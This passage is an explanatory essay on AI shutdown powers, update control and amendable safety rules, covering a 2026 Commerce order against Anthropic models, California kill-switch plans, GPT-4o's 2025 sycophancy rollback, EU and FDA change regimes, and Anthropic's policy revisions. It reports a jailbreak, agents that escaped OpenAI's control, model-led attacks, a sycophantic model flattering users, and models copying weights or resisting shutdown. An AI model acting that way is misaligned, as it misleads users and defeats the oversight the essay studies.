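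The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could let Fable's users find weaknesses in software. Its order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, without trying to separate its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies with Fable built into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who could redirect their software were able to use those instead.

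Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It also called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). In late June the department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively.

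A government can evidently get a hosted model switched off within hours. It is hard to judge whether the government should have done so here, because it hasn't published its evidence in any detail. The case also shows how a restriction on some users can become a pause for all of them. Regulators should find out in advance which partial stops a company can carry out.

### California's shutdown proposals

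California's legislature tried to require a shutdown capability in 2024 through SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The requirement would have covered only models the developer directly controlled.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning in his veto message of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also objected that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could be dangerous too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). That objection is a reason to widen the bill, but it does little to show that large models shouldn't have an off switch. SB 53,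 the compromise that Newsom signed in 2025, relies on disclosure.

Newsom returned to the idea after the July attack. In California's executive order of 18 September, he asked for advice on whether a "kill switch" for frontier models, continuously checked by an independent verification organization, was feasible and would work. The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would impose a duty on companies and give the state a new power.

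Each large developer would need a containment plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check it. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would prepare these plans with cloud providers, and the plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that was sufficient and lift it once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would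 then investigate and update its safety guidance. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the federal bill of July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". This standard is looser in one respect, because a system can be capable of such harm without posing an imminent threat.

CalMatters describes the California power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system, while the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, says it applies when a company isn't already acting (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Drafters will have to settle which condition to use. "Has not acted" is the better wording, because a power that depended on refusal would have been useless in June, when OpenAI's leaders didn't understand what was happening and the company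 hadn't refused anything. Even with that wording, the state could have used the power only if somebody had reported the agents' escape.

California has no such power yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Wiblin points out that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect once signed but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Companies might then sue, most likely arguing that the law restricts speech, reaches beyond California's borders or denies them due process. Companies' right to go to court quickly would help the state answer the due process claim.

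### Limiting the use of AI to design AI

The November recommendations would also let California restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. According to Random Lengths News, the governor warned that this could leave people unable to see or control how AI develops. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

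Officials can tighten a cap gradually, which is an advantage over a shutdown order. But "AI research" is hard to define. An agent that fixes a bug in training software contributes to the next model, and an agent that cleans up the data also contributes, though less directly. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to get around the definition. A simpler flaw is that if the cap were 10% of a company's computing power, a company that doubled its computing power could also double its automated research. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, but it would need frequent revision as algorithms became more efficient.

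Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". According to Wiblin, when Becerra welcomed the recommendations he also named standards, independent verification and incident reporting, but not the cap. The cap may be the part most likely to be dropped from a bill.

### What a shutdown has to reach

A button that stops one copy of a model on one server is not a shutdown capability. A developer that wants a real one needs to be able to do at least the following:

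- find every copy, including older versions and models derived from the same one, which OpenAI failed to do until 29 July
- stop copies on other companies' servers, under contracts that oblige the hosts to act at any hour
- cancel passwords that agents have obtained, and end programs they have left running elsewhere
- warn the services that depend on the model, and know which of them have a fallback
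- keep intruders, and the model itself, away from the shutdown controls
- save a sealed copy and the logs for investigators

No one can reliably stop a model once its weights are published. The developer can ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but it can't delete a copy from someone's own computer. According to Al Bayan, the California recommendations acknowledge that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A regime should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it releases a hosted model.

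A shutdown power is still useful even though a banned user could switch to a downloaded model. The July attack came from models that OpenAI ran itself, and stopping them ended the attack. A power over hosted models also allows time to repair software before a downloadable model can attack it.

### Testing the switch with a drill

The California plan would require companies to look for ways a shutdown might fail, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere or outsiders reaching the controls. A drill could test this in the following way:

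1. An outside evaluator chooses the date and doesn't tell the people who will be on call.
2. The evaluator hides harmless test models in places the company might overlook, such as an old research cluster and a rented cloud server.
3. At three in the morning, the evaluator raises the alarm and starts a clock.
4. The staff on call carry out the shutdown. The evaluator records when the last copy stops and which ones they missed.
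5. A second team plays the intruders. It tries to block the shutdown, and also to trigger one without permission.
6. Customers who have volunteered switch to their fallbacks and report what broke.

A company will not practice shutdowns every month on a product with millions of users, but it could run the full drill on a new model before release and later rehearse on a small part of its traffic. The hospital can practice more easily because it can switch off the triage model on a quiet night, with extra nurses on duty, and learn whether they still know how to sort patients by hand.

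Passing drills can make people too confident. If a shutdown switch works in ten independent drills in a row, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 26% of the time, because a switch with that failure rate would still pass all ten drills about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Real emergencies will also differ from the drills. A system that resisted being stopped would weaken every option for restricting it, from blocking one action to halting training.

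### Protecting operators and the people who depend on them

An operator facing a shutdown needs written reasons, an expiry date, a way to appeal and, if there is time, advance notice. The two American examples provide these safeguards to different degrees.

| Safeguard | Commerce Department order, June 2026 | California recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes | Immediate effect, but the developer has the first responsibility to act |
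| Reasons | No detailed written support, according to Anthropic | Compelling evidence |
| Scope | Foreign nationals; in practice, every customer | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| End | After 18 days, when the department decided | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Appeal | Narrow, since US law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review | Challenge in court, with a temporary injunction available |

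California's version is much better, but it would be safer if orders expired after a fixed period, say seven days, because the officials who issued an order may not want to admit there was never any danger.

Appeals also have to be fast. When Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk, it won a preliminary injunction within the same month, but the judge delayed the injunction's effect for another seven days, according to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. That is quick for a federal court, but the developer of a wrongly stopped model could lose many customers in those weeks. A shutdown law could require a hearing within 72 hours and keep the order in force until then.

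Officials should also have to tell the court who supplied their evidence. Engadget reports that the Commerce Department acted in June after warnings from companies including Amazon, which develops its own AI models. A competitor's warning may be accurate, but the judge should know that it came from a competitor.

The most practical objection to shutdown powers is that they cause outages for people who have usually done nothing wrong. Stopping a system can even increase the danger that the shutdown was meant to reduce. Mythos 5 helps organisations find flaws in their own software, so the defenders of critical infrastructure were without that help for part of June. The department sensibly corrected this by restoring access to about 100 organisations first. A regulator could draw up such a list in advance, and should put hospitals near the top.

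## Changing a system that is already in use

Switching off the triage model protects the patients in tonight's queue, but the hospital will probably want it back once it is repaired. The repair can introduce new errors. Suppose the developer retrains the model on more records of older women with chest pain, then runs both versions on 10,000 past patients. The old version put 60 of them dangerously low in the queue. The new version places 40 of those 60 correctly but puts 25 others dangerously low. The total falls from 60 to 45, but the new version would endanger 25 patients whom the old version placed correctly.

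The committee that approved the old version had good evidence about those 25 patients, and retraining the system made that evidence worthless. Repeating the whole assessment after every update would solve this, but it would be slow and expensive, and developers might leave known faults unfixed to avoid it.

### What can change, and who can see it

An AI product can change a great deal without any change to the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, also counts changes to the software around the model, to its safeguards and to the people responsible for overseeing it.

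| What changes | Example | What users can see | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the triage model | Different answers, if they remember the old ones | A new version number, if the developer records one |
| Instructions | The developer tells a chatbot to be less flattering | A change of tone | Usually nothing, unless it asks for the text |
| Tools | An agent that books scans gains access to email | A new ability, if somebody announces it | An entry in the technical documents |
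| Permissions | The agent may book scans without a doctor's approval | The missing approval step | The logs, on request |
| Surrounding software | The hospital lowers the score that counts as urgent | A longer urgent queue | Very little, since the developer may not know either |

A version number that tracks only the weights would miss four of these five kinds of change, so the hospital's records should identify the whole configuration that produced each decision.

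### A procedure for changing the triage model

A full procedure for the retrained model might run like this:

1. The developer writes down the fault, the proposed change, the reason for expecting it to work and anything else it might affect.
2. The developer tests the new version on the fault and on a fixed set of cases that the old version handled well. It counts every case that went from right to wrong, as well as the average.
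3. The clinical committee decides on any retraining or new threshold. The hospital's software staff can approve a small change, such as a clearer label on the screen.
4. One emergency department uses the new version while the others keep the old one.
5. Before their first shift with it, nurses get a short list of the kinds of patient the model now treats differently.
6. A doctor reviews the new version's placements, and the patient-safety office compares the error rate with the old one.
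7. The hospital keeps the old version ready to run. If dangerous errors pass a limit that the committee set beforehand, the senior nurse goes back to it without asking anyone.

The trial in the first department has to be long enough to reveal rare errors. As in an audit, reliably catching an error that affects one patient in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. A department with 100,000 patients a year would reach that number in 11 days if a doctor checked every placement. A weekend trial would probably miss the error.

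Developers can get around the committee by splitting a large change into ten small ones. To prevent this, the committee could compare each new version with the last one it approved in full, even if the latest change is small. Security fixes need an exception, because waiting for approval would leave the system open to attack. The hospital could install them immediately and have the committee review them within a few days.

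### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had most of these steps in place in April 2025 and still released an update that it had to withdraw within days. It released the update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

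OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, an explanation that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". It published a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

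Several tests missed the fault:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a sycophantic model can harm people who mean no harm at all.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- No test required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

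Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company chose the good numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because people tend to enjoy flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the trial then measured whether users liked the answers. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. A test has to measure something other than what the training already rewards.

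OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions, and would add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's own staff would still weigh a tester's doubts against a release that the company wants to make. An independent committee might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to favour the release.

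### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act specifies when a modified system must be reassessed. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs another assessment. Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires this even if the current deployer continues to use the system. A hospital that makes such a change itself becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

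It is often hard to know whether a change affects compliance. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Using it to choose staff for promotion, with new data and an added feature that analyses videos, would probably be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's settings menu. The lower cut-off can change who gets a job even if the code and training data stay the same.

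The Act's introductory text suggests a low threshold for requiring a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. However, a new assessment needn't repeat everything. Schnurr points to EU guidance on product rules that lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

Checking AI systems one at a time can miss a fault that arises from how they are connected. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors before, during and after surgery. The first estimates each patient's risk, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to set how readily it alerts staff. The first vendor carries out a planned recalibration on newer patients, which improves the estimates for elderly people. The alarm now receives scores unlike those its own vendor tested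 it on, so it may fail to warn staff about a patient who is getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it should test the alarm with the new scores before accepting the update.

The rule also encourages providers to describe future changes very broadly in the first assessment, so that almost anything they do later counts as planned. Assessors can counter this by rejecting plans that don't set limits. The transitional rules give providers a reason not to make significant changes to older systems. According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital's vendor could therefore avoid the new duties for years by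 leaving an old triage model and its faults unchanged.

General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because they have no initial high-risk assessment to compare a new version with. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has examined ways to measure how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. Such a measure could help regulators decide when to treat a modified model as a new one.

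### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA allows the maker of a medical AI device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a short list of specific changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks, separately and together. The FDA issued a newer version of this guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes it as working in the same basic way.

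The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is enforceable. If a new version fails a test in the plan, the maker is supposed to record the failure and not release that version. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

The plan covers the method as well as the result. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the maker has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application. In another, a maker retrains an intensive-care alarm and unexpectedly finds that the alarm can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker can't advertise this without applying again, because nobody has reviewed how it tested the predictions.

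Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 included such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of those were in radiology. Most of these authorisations came before the FDA finalised its guidance that December.

### One scan reader under both laws

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. Its maker then developed a second version, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the program identified, and specificity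 is the share of the other 217 that it correctly ruled out.

| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed because the plan required only good evidence that it was less than ten percentage points worse than the first. For sensitivity, ten points is about eight of the 83 patients with the disease. The second version found three more of those patients and raised three fewer false alarms, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

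With a margin that wide, performance could fall a long way over a series of updates. Three updates that each lowered it by four points would all pass when compared with the previous version, but the total drop would be twelve points. In its guidance, the FDA addresses this by asking makers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one.

Using the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but if the maker keeps reusing them, a bad version could eventually pass by luck. Suppose the maker tried 20 versions that should all fail, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. There is no sign that this happened with Fibresolve, but some of the researchers work for its maker, so a regulator would want to know how many versions the company tried.

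The averages also do not show that, among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease. The update therefore would not help a hospital that wants to diagnose patients earlier.

If the maker sold Fibresolve in the EU once the high-risk duties applied, the update would probably not be a substantial modification, provided the first conformity assessment had covered the new inputs and the limits. The maker would have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23), because the exception in Article 43(4) is for systems that continue to learn in use, and Fibresolve stays fixed between versions. If the maker hadn't planned the change, it would probably need a new assessment despite the better results, because the definition doesn't exempt improvements.

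For now, an update that the AI Act allows could still require a new assessment under the EU's separate law on medical devices. The Commission proposed adding change plans to that law in December 2025, but legislators were still negotiating when Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) wrote *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to leave their models unchanged after release.

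The FDA's design is better for a tool like this, because a doctor can eventually establish the right diagnosis and the maker can agree on numbers beforehand. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an agent that does many kinds of work, because change plans cover only what a maker can anticipate, as Freyer and colleagues point out.

### What users no longer know after an update

An update can comply with the law and still mislead the system's users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when expert users can't explain why a new version responds to the same input differently from the old one. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience out of date without their knowing.

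The main example is a system that advises whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months of use, new software on the hospital's scanners alters the images slightly, so the developer retrains the model. Average accuracy improves and no law requires a new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often.

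Four days later, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about the update follows the system's advice to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can prove that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Announcing every update wouldn't help, because busy doctors would stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold instead. Let *m*(*t*) be a list of measurements of the system at time *t*, with *t*₀ the day it went into use. The developer tells users about an update at time *t* if

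Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*)) > ε

where Δ measures how far apart the two lists are and ε is a limit chosen beforehand. The simplest Δ adds up the sizes of the differences. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.92 to 0.93, specificity falls from 0.88 to 0.87, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.41. The total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.13, so a limit of 0.10 would trigger a notice.

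If the developer hadn't measured transfers among the over-75s, the total would be 0.02 and nobody would hear about the update. The choice of measurements therefore matters at least as much as the limit, and doctors should help choose what to measure.

The rule also has a flaw, because it always compares the system with how it worked on its first day. Suppose an update changes the system a lot, doctors get used to the new version, and a later update reverses the change. The total change is then close to zero and triggers no notice, even though the system no longer works the way the doctors expect. Comparing each update with the last version users were told about would fix this.

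To tell doctors in a hurry about an update, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short on-screen banner with the date of the update and the group of patients it affects. Tapping the banner would open a comparison of the old and new versions, and auditors would get a full record. They also want the hospital to confirm that it received the notice. They haven't yet tested any of this on doctors.

### Amending the principles behind a model

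Some developers also publish the principles they train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. An amendment to either document can eventually affect every product built on that company's models, so it deserves at least as much care as a new threshold in one hospital's system.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep the power to amend the document that sets out how their models should behave. The state laws on frontier models set no procedure for changing such documents. OpenAI has published dated versions of its document, the Model Spec, with a list of changes, so outsiders can compare them. When Anthropic published a much longer version of its constitution in January 2026, it said that it expected to revise the document and that some specialised models were not covered.

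Two AI companies have given the public some influence over the principles for their models, but each company decided which of the public's views to adopt. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and changed parts of the Model Spec in response.

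Anthropic has also asked its own models to comment on drafts of the principles. This fits Hanazawa's view that AI may be a witness but should not make the decision. But a model trained on one version of the principles may favour them because of that training, so its approval is weak evidence that they are right.

A model's behavior can change without any change to its written principles. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Amending the principles may also have no effect on a model until the developer trains or instructs it differently. Developers should therefore publish which version of the principles they used for each model, along with tests of how well the model follows them.

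If a developer publishes an amendment on the day it releases the new model, critics are too late to influence it and can only ask for another change. A better rule would require the developer to publish the proposed wording, with its reasons, 30 days before training a model on it, and to answer the main objections. Urgent corrections could take effect at once and go through the same process afterwards.

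## Changing the rules themselves

The hospital's table of powers lets a nurse stop the triage model when it places a patient dangerously low in the queue. Suppose the hospital replaces the model with an agent that also orders scans. The nurse's rule wouldn't cover a patient who is first in the queue but gets the wrong scan. The hospital's board could quickly amend the table to cover scans, but the same power would let it quickly remove the nurse's rule after an expensive false alarm.

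Legislatures have the same difficulty. Hart's rules of change settle who may amend a rule, but not how hard it should be to amend. A rule that takes years to change becomes outdated, but if those bound by a rule can change it within a week, they may remove it just when it starts to burden them.

### How the 10^26 threshold goes stale

SB 53 defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. This threshold is a proxy for what the model can do, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to train more efficiently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which efficiency triples in a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed the law, with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028. Even if efficiency only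 doubled each year, the figure would fall to an eighth of the threshold in three years.

The biggest developers also use more computing every year, so the threshold will still cover their newest models. It will miss models that need less computing to reach the abilities that worried legislators in 2025. That is tolerable if the law is meant to identify unfamiliar dangers at the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous if it takes less computing to train.

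Developers can also make a model more capable in ways the definition may not count. In the text in AGORA, the computing total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model. The text doesn't mention the computing behind a different model whose answers the developer used as training data, and it doesn't cover the extra computing a model uses to reason for longer when it answers.

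The compute threshold is hard to replace. California's Department of Technology, which advises the Legislature on the definition, must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A test of dangerous abilities would better identify which models are dangerous, but nobody can run it before a model is trained. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission designate models trained with less compute on other grounds.

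### Devices for keeping rules current

| Device | Example | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | SB 53's yearly advice on definitions | Department of Technology advises, Legislature decides | About a year from advice to a law in force | Anyone, by lobbying before the vote; courts on constitutional grounds |
| Scheduled review | EU AI Act, Article 112 | Commission reviews; Parliament and Council make most amendments | Yearly for the lists of banned and high-risk uses; the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and member states, during the legislation |
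| Delegated updating | The EU's 10^25 threshold | Commission | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Parliament or Council can block it; EU courts can annul it |
| Standards and codes | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts draft, Commission approves | About nine months | Companies can refuse to sign |
| Expiry date | Utah's AI Policy Act | State legislature | A date fixed in the law | Opponents need only block renewal |
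| Emergency order | The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic | The department | 90 minutes to comply | Courts, on narrow grounds |

California's first definitions report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports lists the report as an annual duty with no end date. If the Legislature acted on the first report through an ordinary bill, the new definition would take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. With efficiency tripling every year, developers would by then need about a twelfth as much computing to match a 2025 model. The Legislature may also ignore the report, though requiring it to vote on the report within, say, 90 days would at least make a refusal public.

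California has twice considered letting officials update the definitions in its AI bills. In 2024, amendments to SB 1047 would have let a state division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators kept control over which companies the law covers, but updates will take longer.

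The EU has a better compromise, in which the Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under SB 53, the state can accept federal incident-reporting rules only if they are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A similar safeguard would let an agency widen a law's coverage but require the Legislature's consent to narrow it. The objection is that rules would pile up, because agencies could add companies more easily than remove them.

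Under Article 112, the Commission checks the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but the most important review, its first general evaluation, isn't due until five years after the Act entered into force. Anthropic (2026) recalls that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its original policy in September 2023. Two and a half years later, they could browse the web, use computers and take many steps on their own.

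Standards can include details too fine for a statute, but they can be slow to write. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which helped delay the Act itself. The code of practice for general-purpose models took about nine months, partly because it was voluntary. Meta refused to sign it but still has to comply with the Act.

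An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a rule. Utah's 2024 law on disclosing AI use was due to lapse in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed when businesses have to tell customers they are dealing with AI. But a deadlocked legislature can let a good rule lapse, so expiry dates suit powers to restrict people, such as shutdown orders, better than duties that protect them.

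Emergency orders are the fastest way to change the rules and the least open to challenge. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* reports that the Commerce Department's June order came only days after Anthropic launched the two models. Customers could not reliably tell from the order what would trigger another. An agency that issues such an order should have to propose a permanent rule or drop the matter.

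### Rules that companies write for themselves

Safety frameworks have the opposite problem, because the companies they bind can amend them quickly. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A company may weaken its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later, and nobody has to approve the explanation. A company that expects to break its framework, and so risk a penalty of up to $1 million, can amend it beforehand. A stricter law could let companies tighten their rules at once but require an outside auditor to publish an opinion before any loosening takes effect.

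Anthropic gave a mild example in 2024 of amending a rule after a lapse. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval for the change, though a regulator might well have agreed to it.

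### Anthropic's policy in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy originally promised that if a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). One purpose of such conditional promises, according to the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is to give a company a strong reason to hurry with its safeguards, because it is not allowed to train a model until they are ready.

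Anthropic issued seven versions in 2025 and 2026, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Added or redefined | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automated AI research | The promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one |
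| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders, at ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals | The implied promise to pause; the requirement for ASL-4 security |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; a reminder that the company may still choose to pause | |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
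| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A duty to disclose redactions in risk reports | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance; a narrower reading of the AI research threshold |

The largest change was to the rules on when Anthropic would stop training or delete a model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would pause training if ASL-3 security wasn't ready and a new model was as capable as one that needed it. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

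Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Protection against theft by the most capable states has moved to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

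Anthropic gave three connected reasons for version 3.0: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

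Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and will trust such promises less. In a second post, thezvi describes the new version as a plan that rests on trust, since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Williams and Freund also disliked dropping the commitment to pause at first, but they came to see the change more favourably because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and because the risk reports explain decisions that other companies keep private. They still worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

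Williams and Freund are right that an honest plan is better than a promise nobody means to keep. But Anthropic could instead have let an outside body decide whether the conditions in the old footnote had been met. The company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. Version 3.2 gave the Trust real powers over reviews but no veto over amendments. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies governing every relevant developer would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

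California's SB 53 may not cover these changes at all. Anthropic handles some legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can amend its better-known policy without altering the document that the state can enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, records the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. SB 53 does require a framework to describe the developer's approach to the risks of internal use, but a developer could meet that requirement while committing to very little.

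### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

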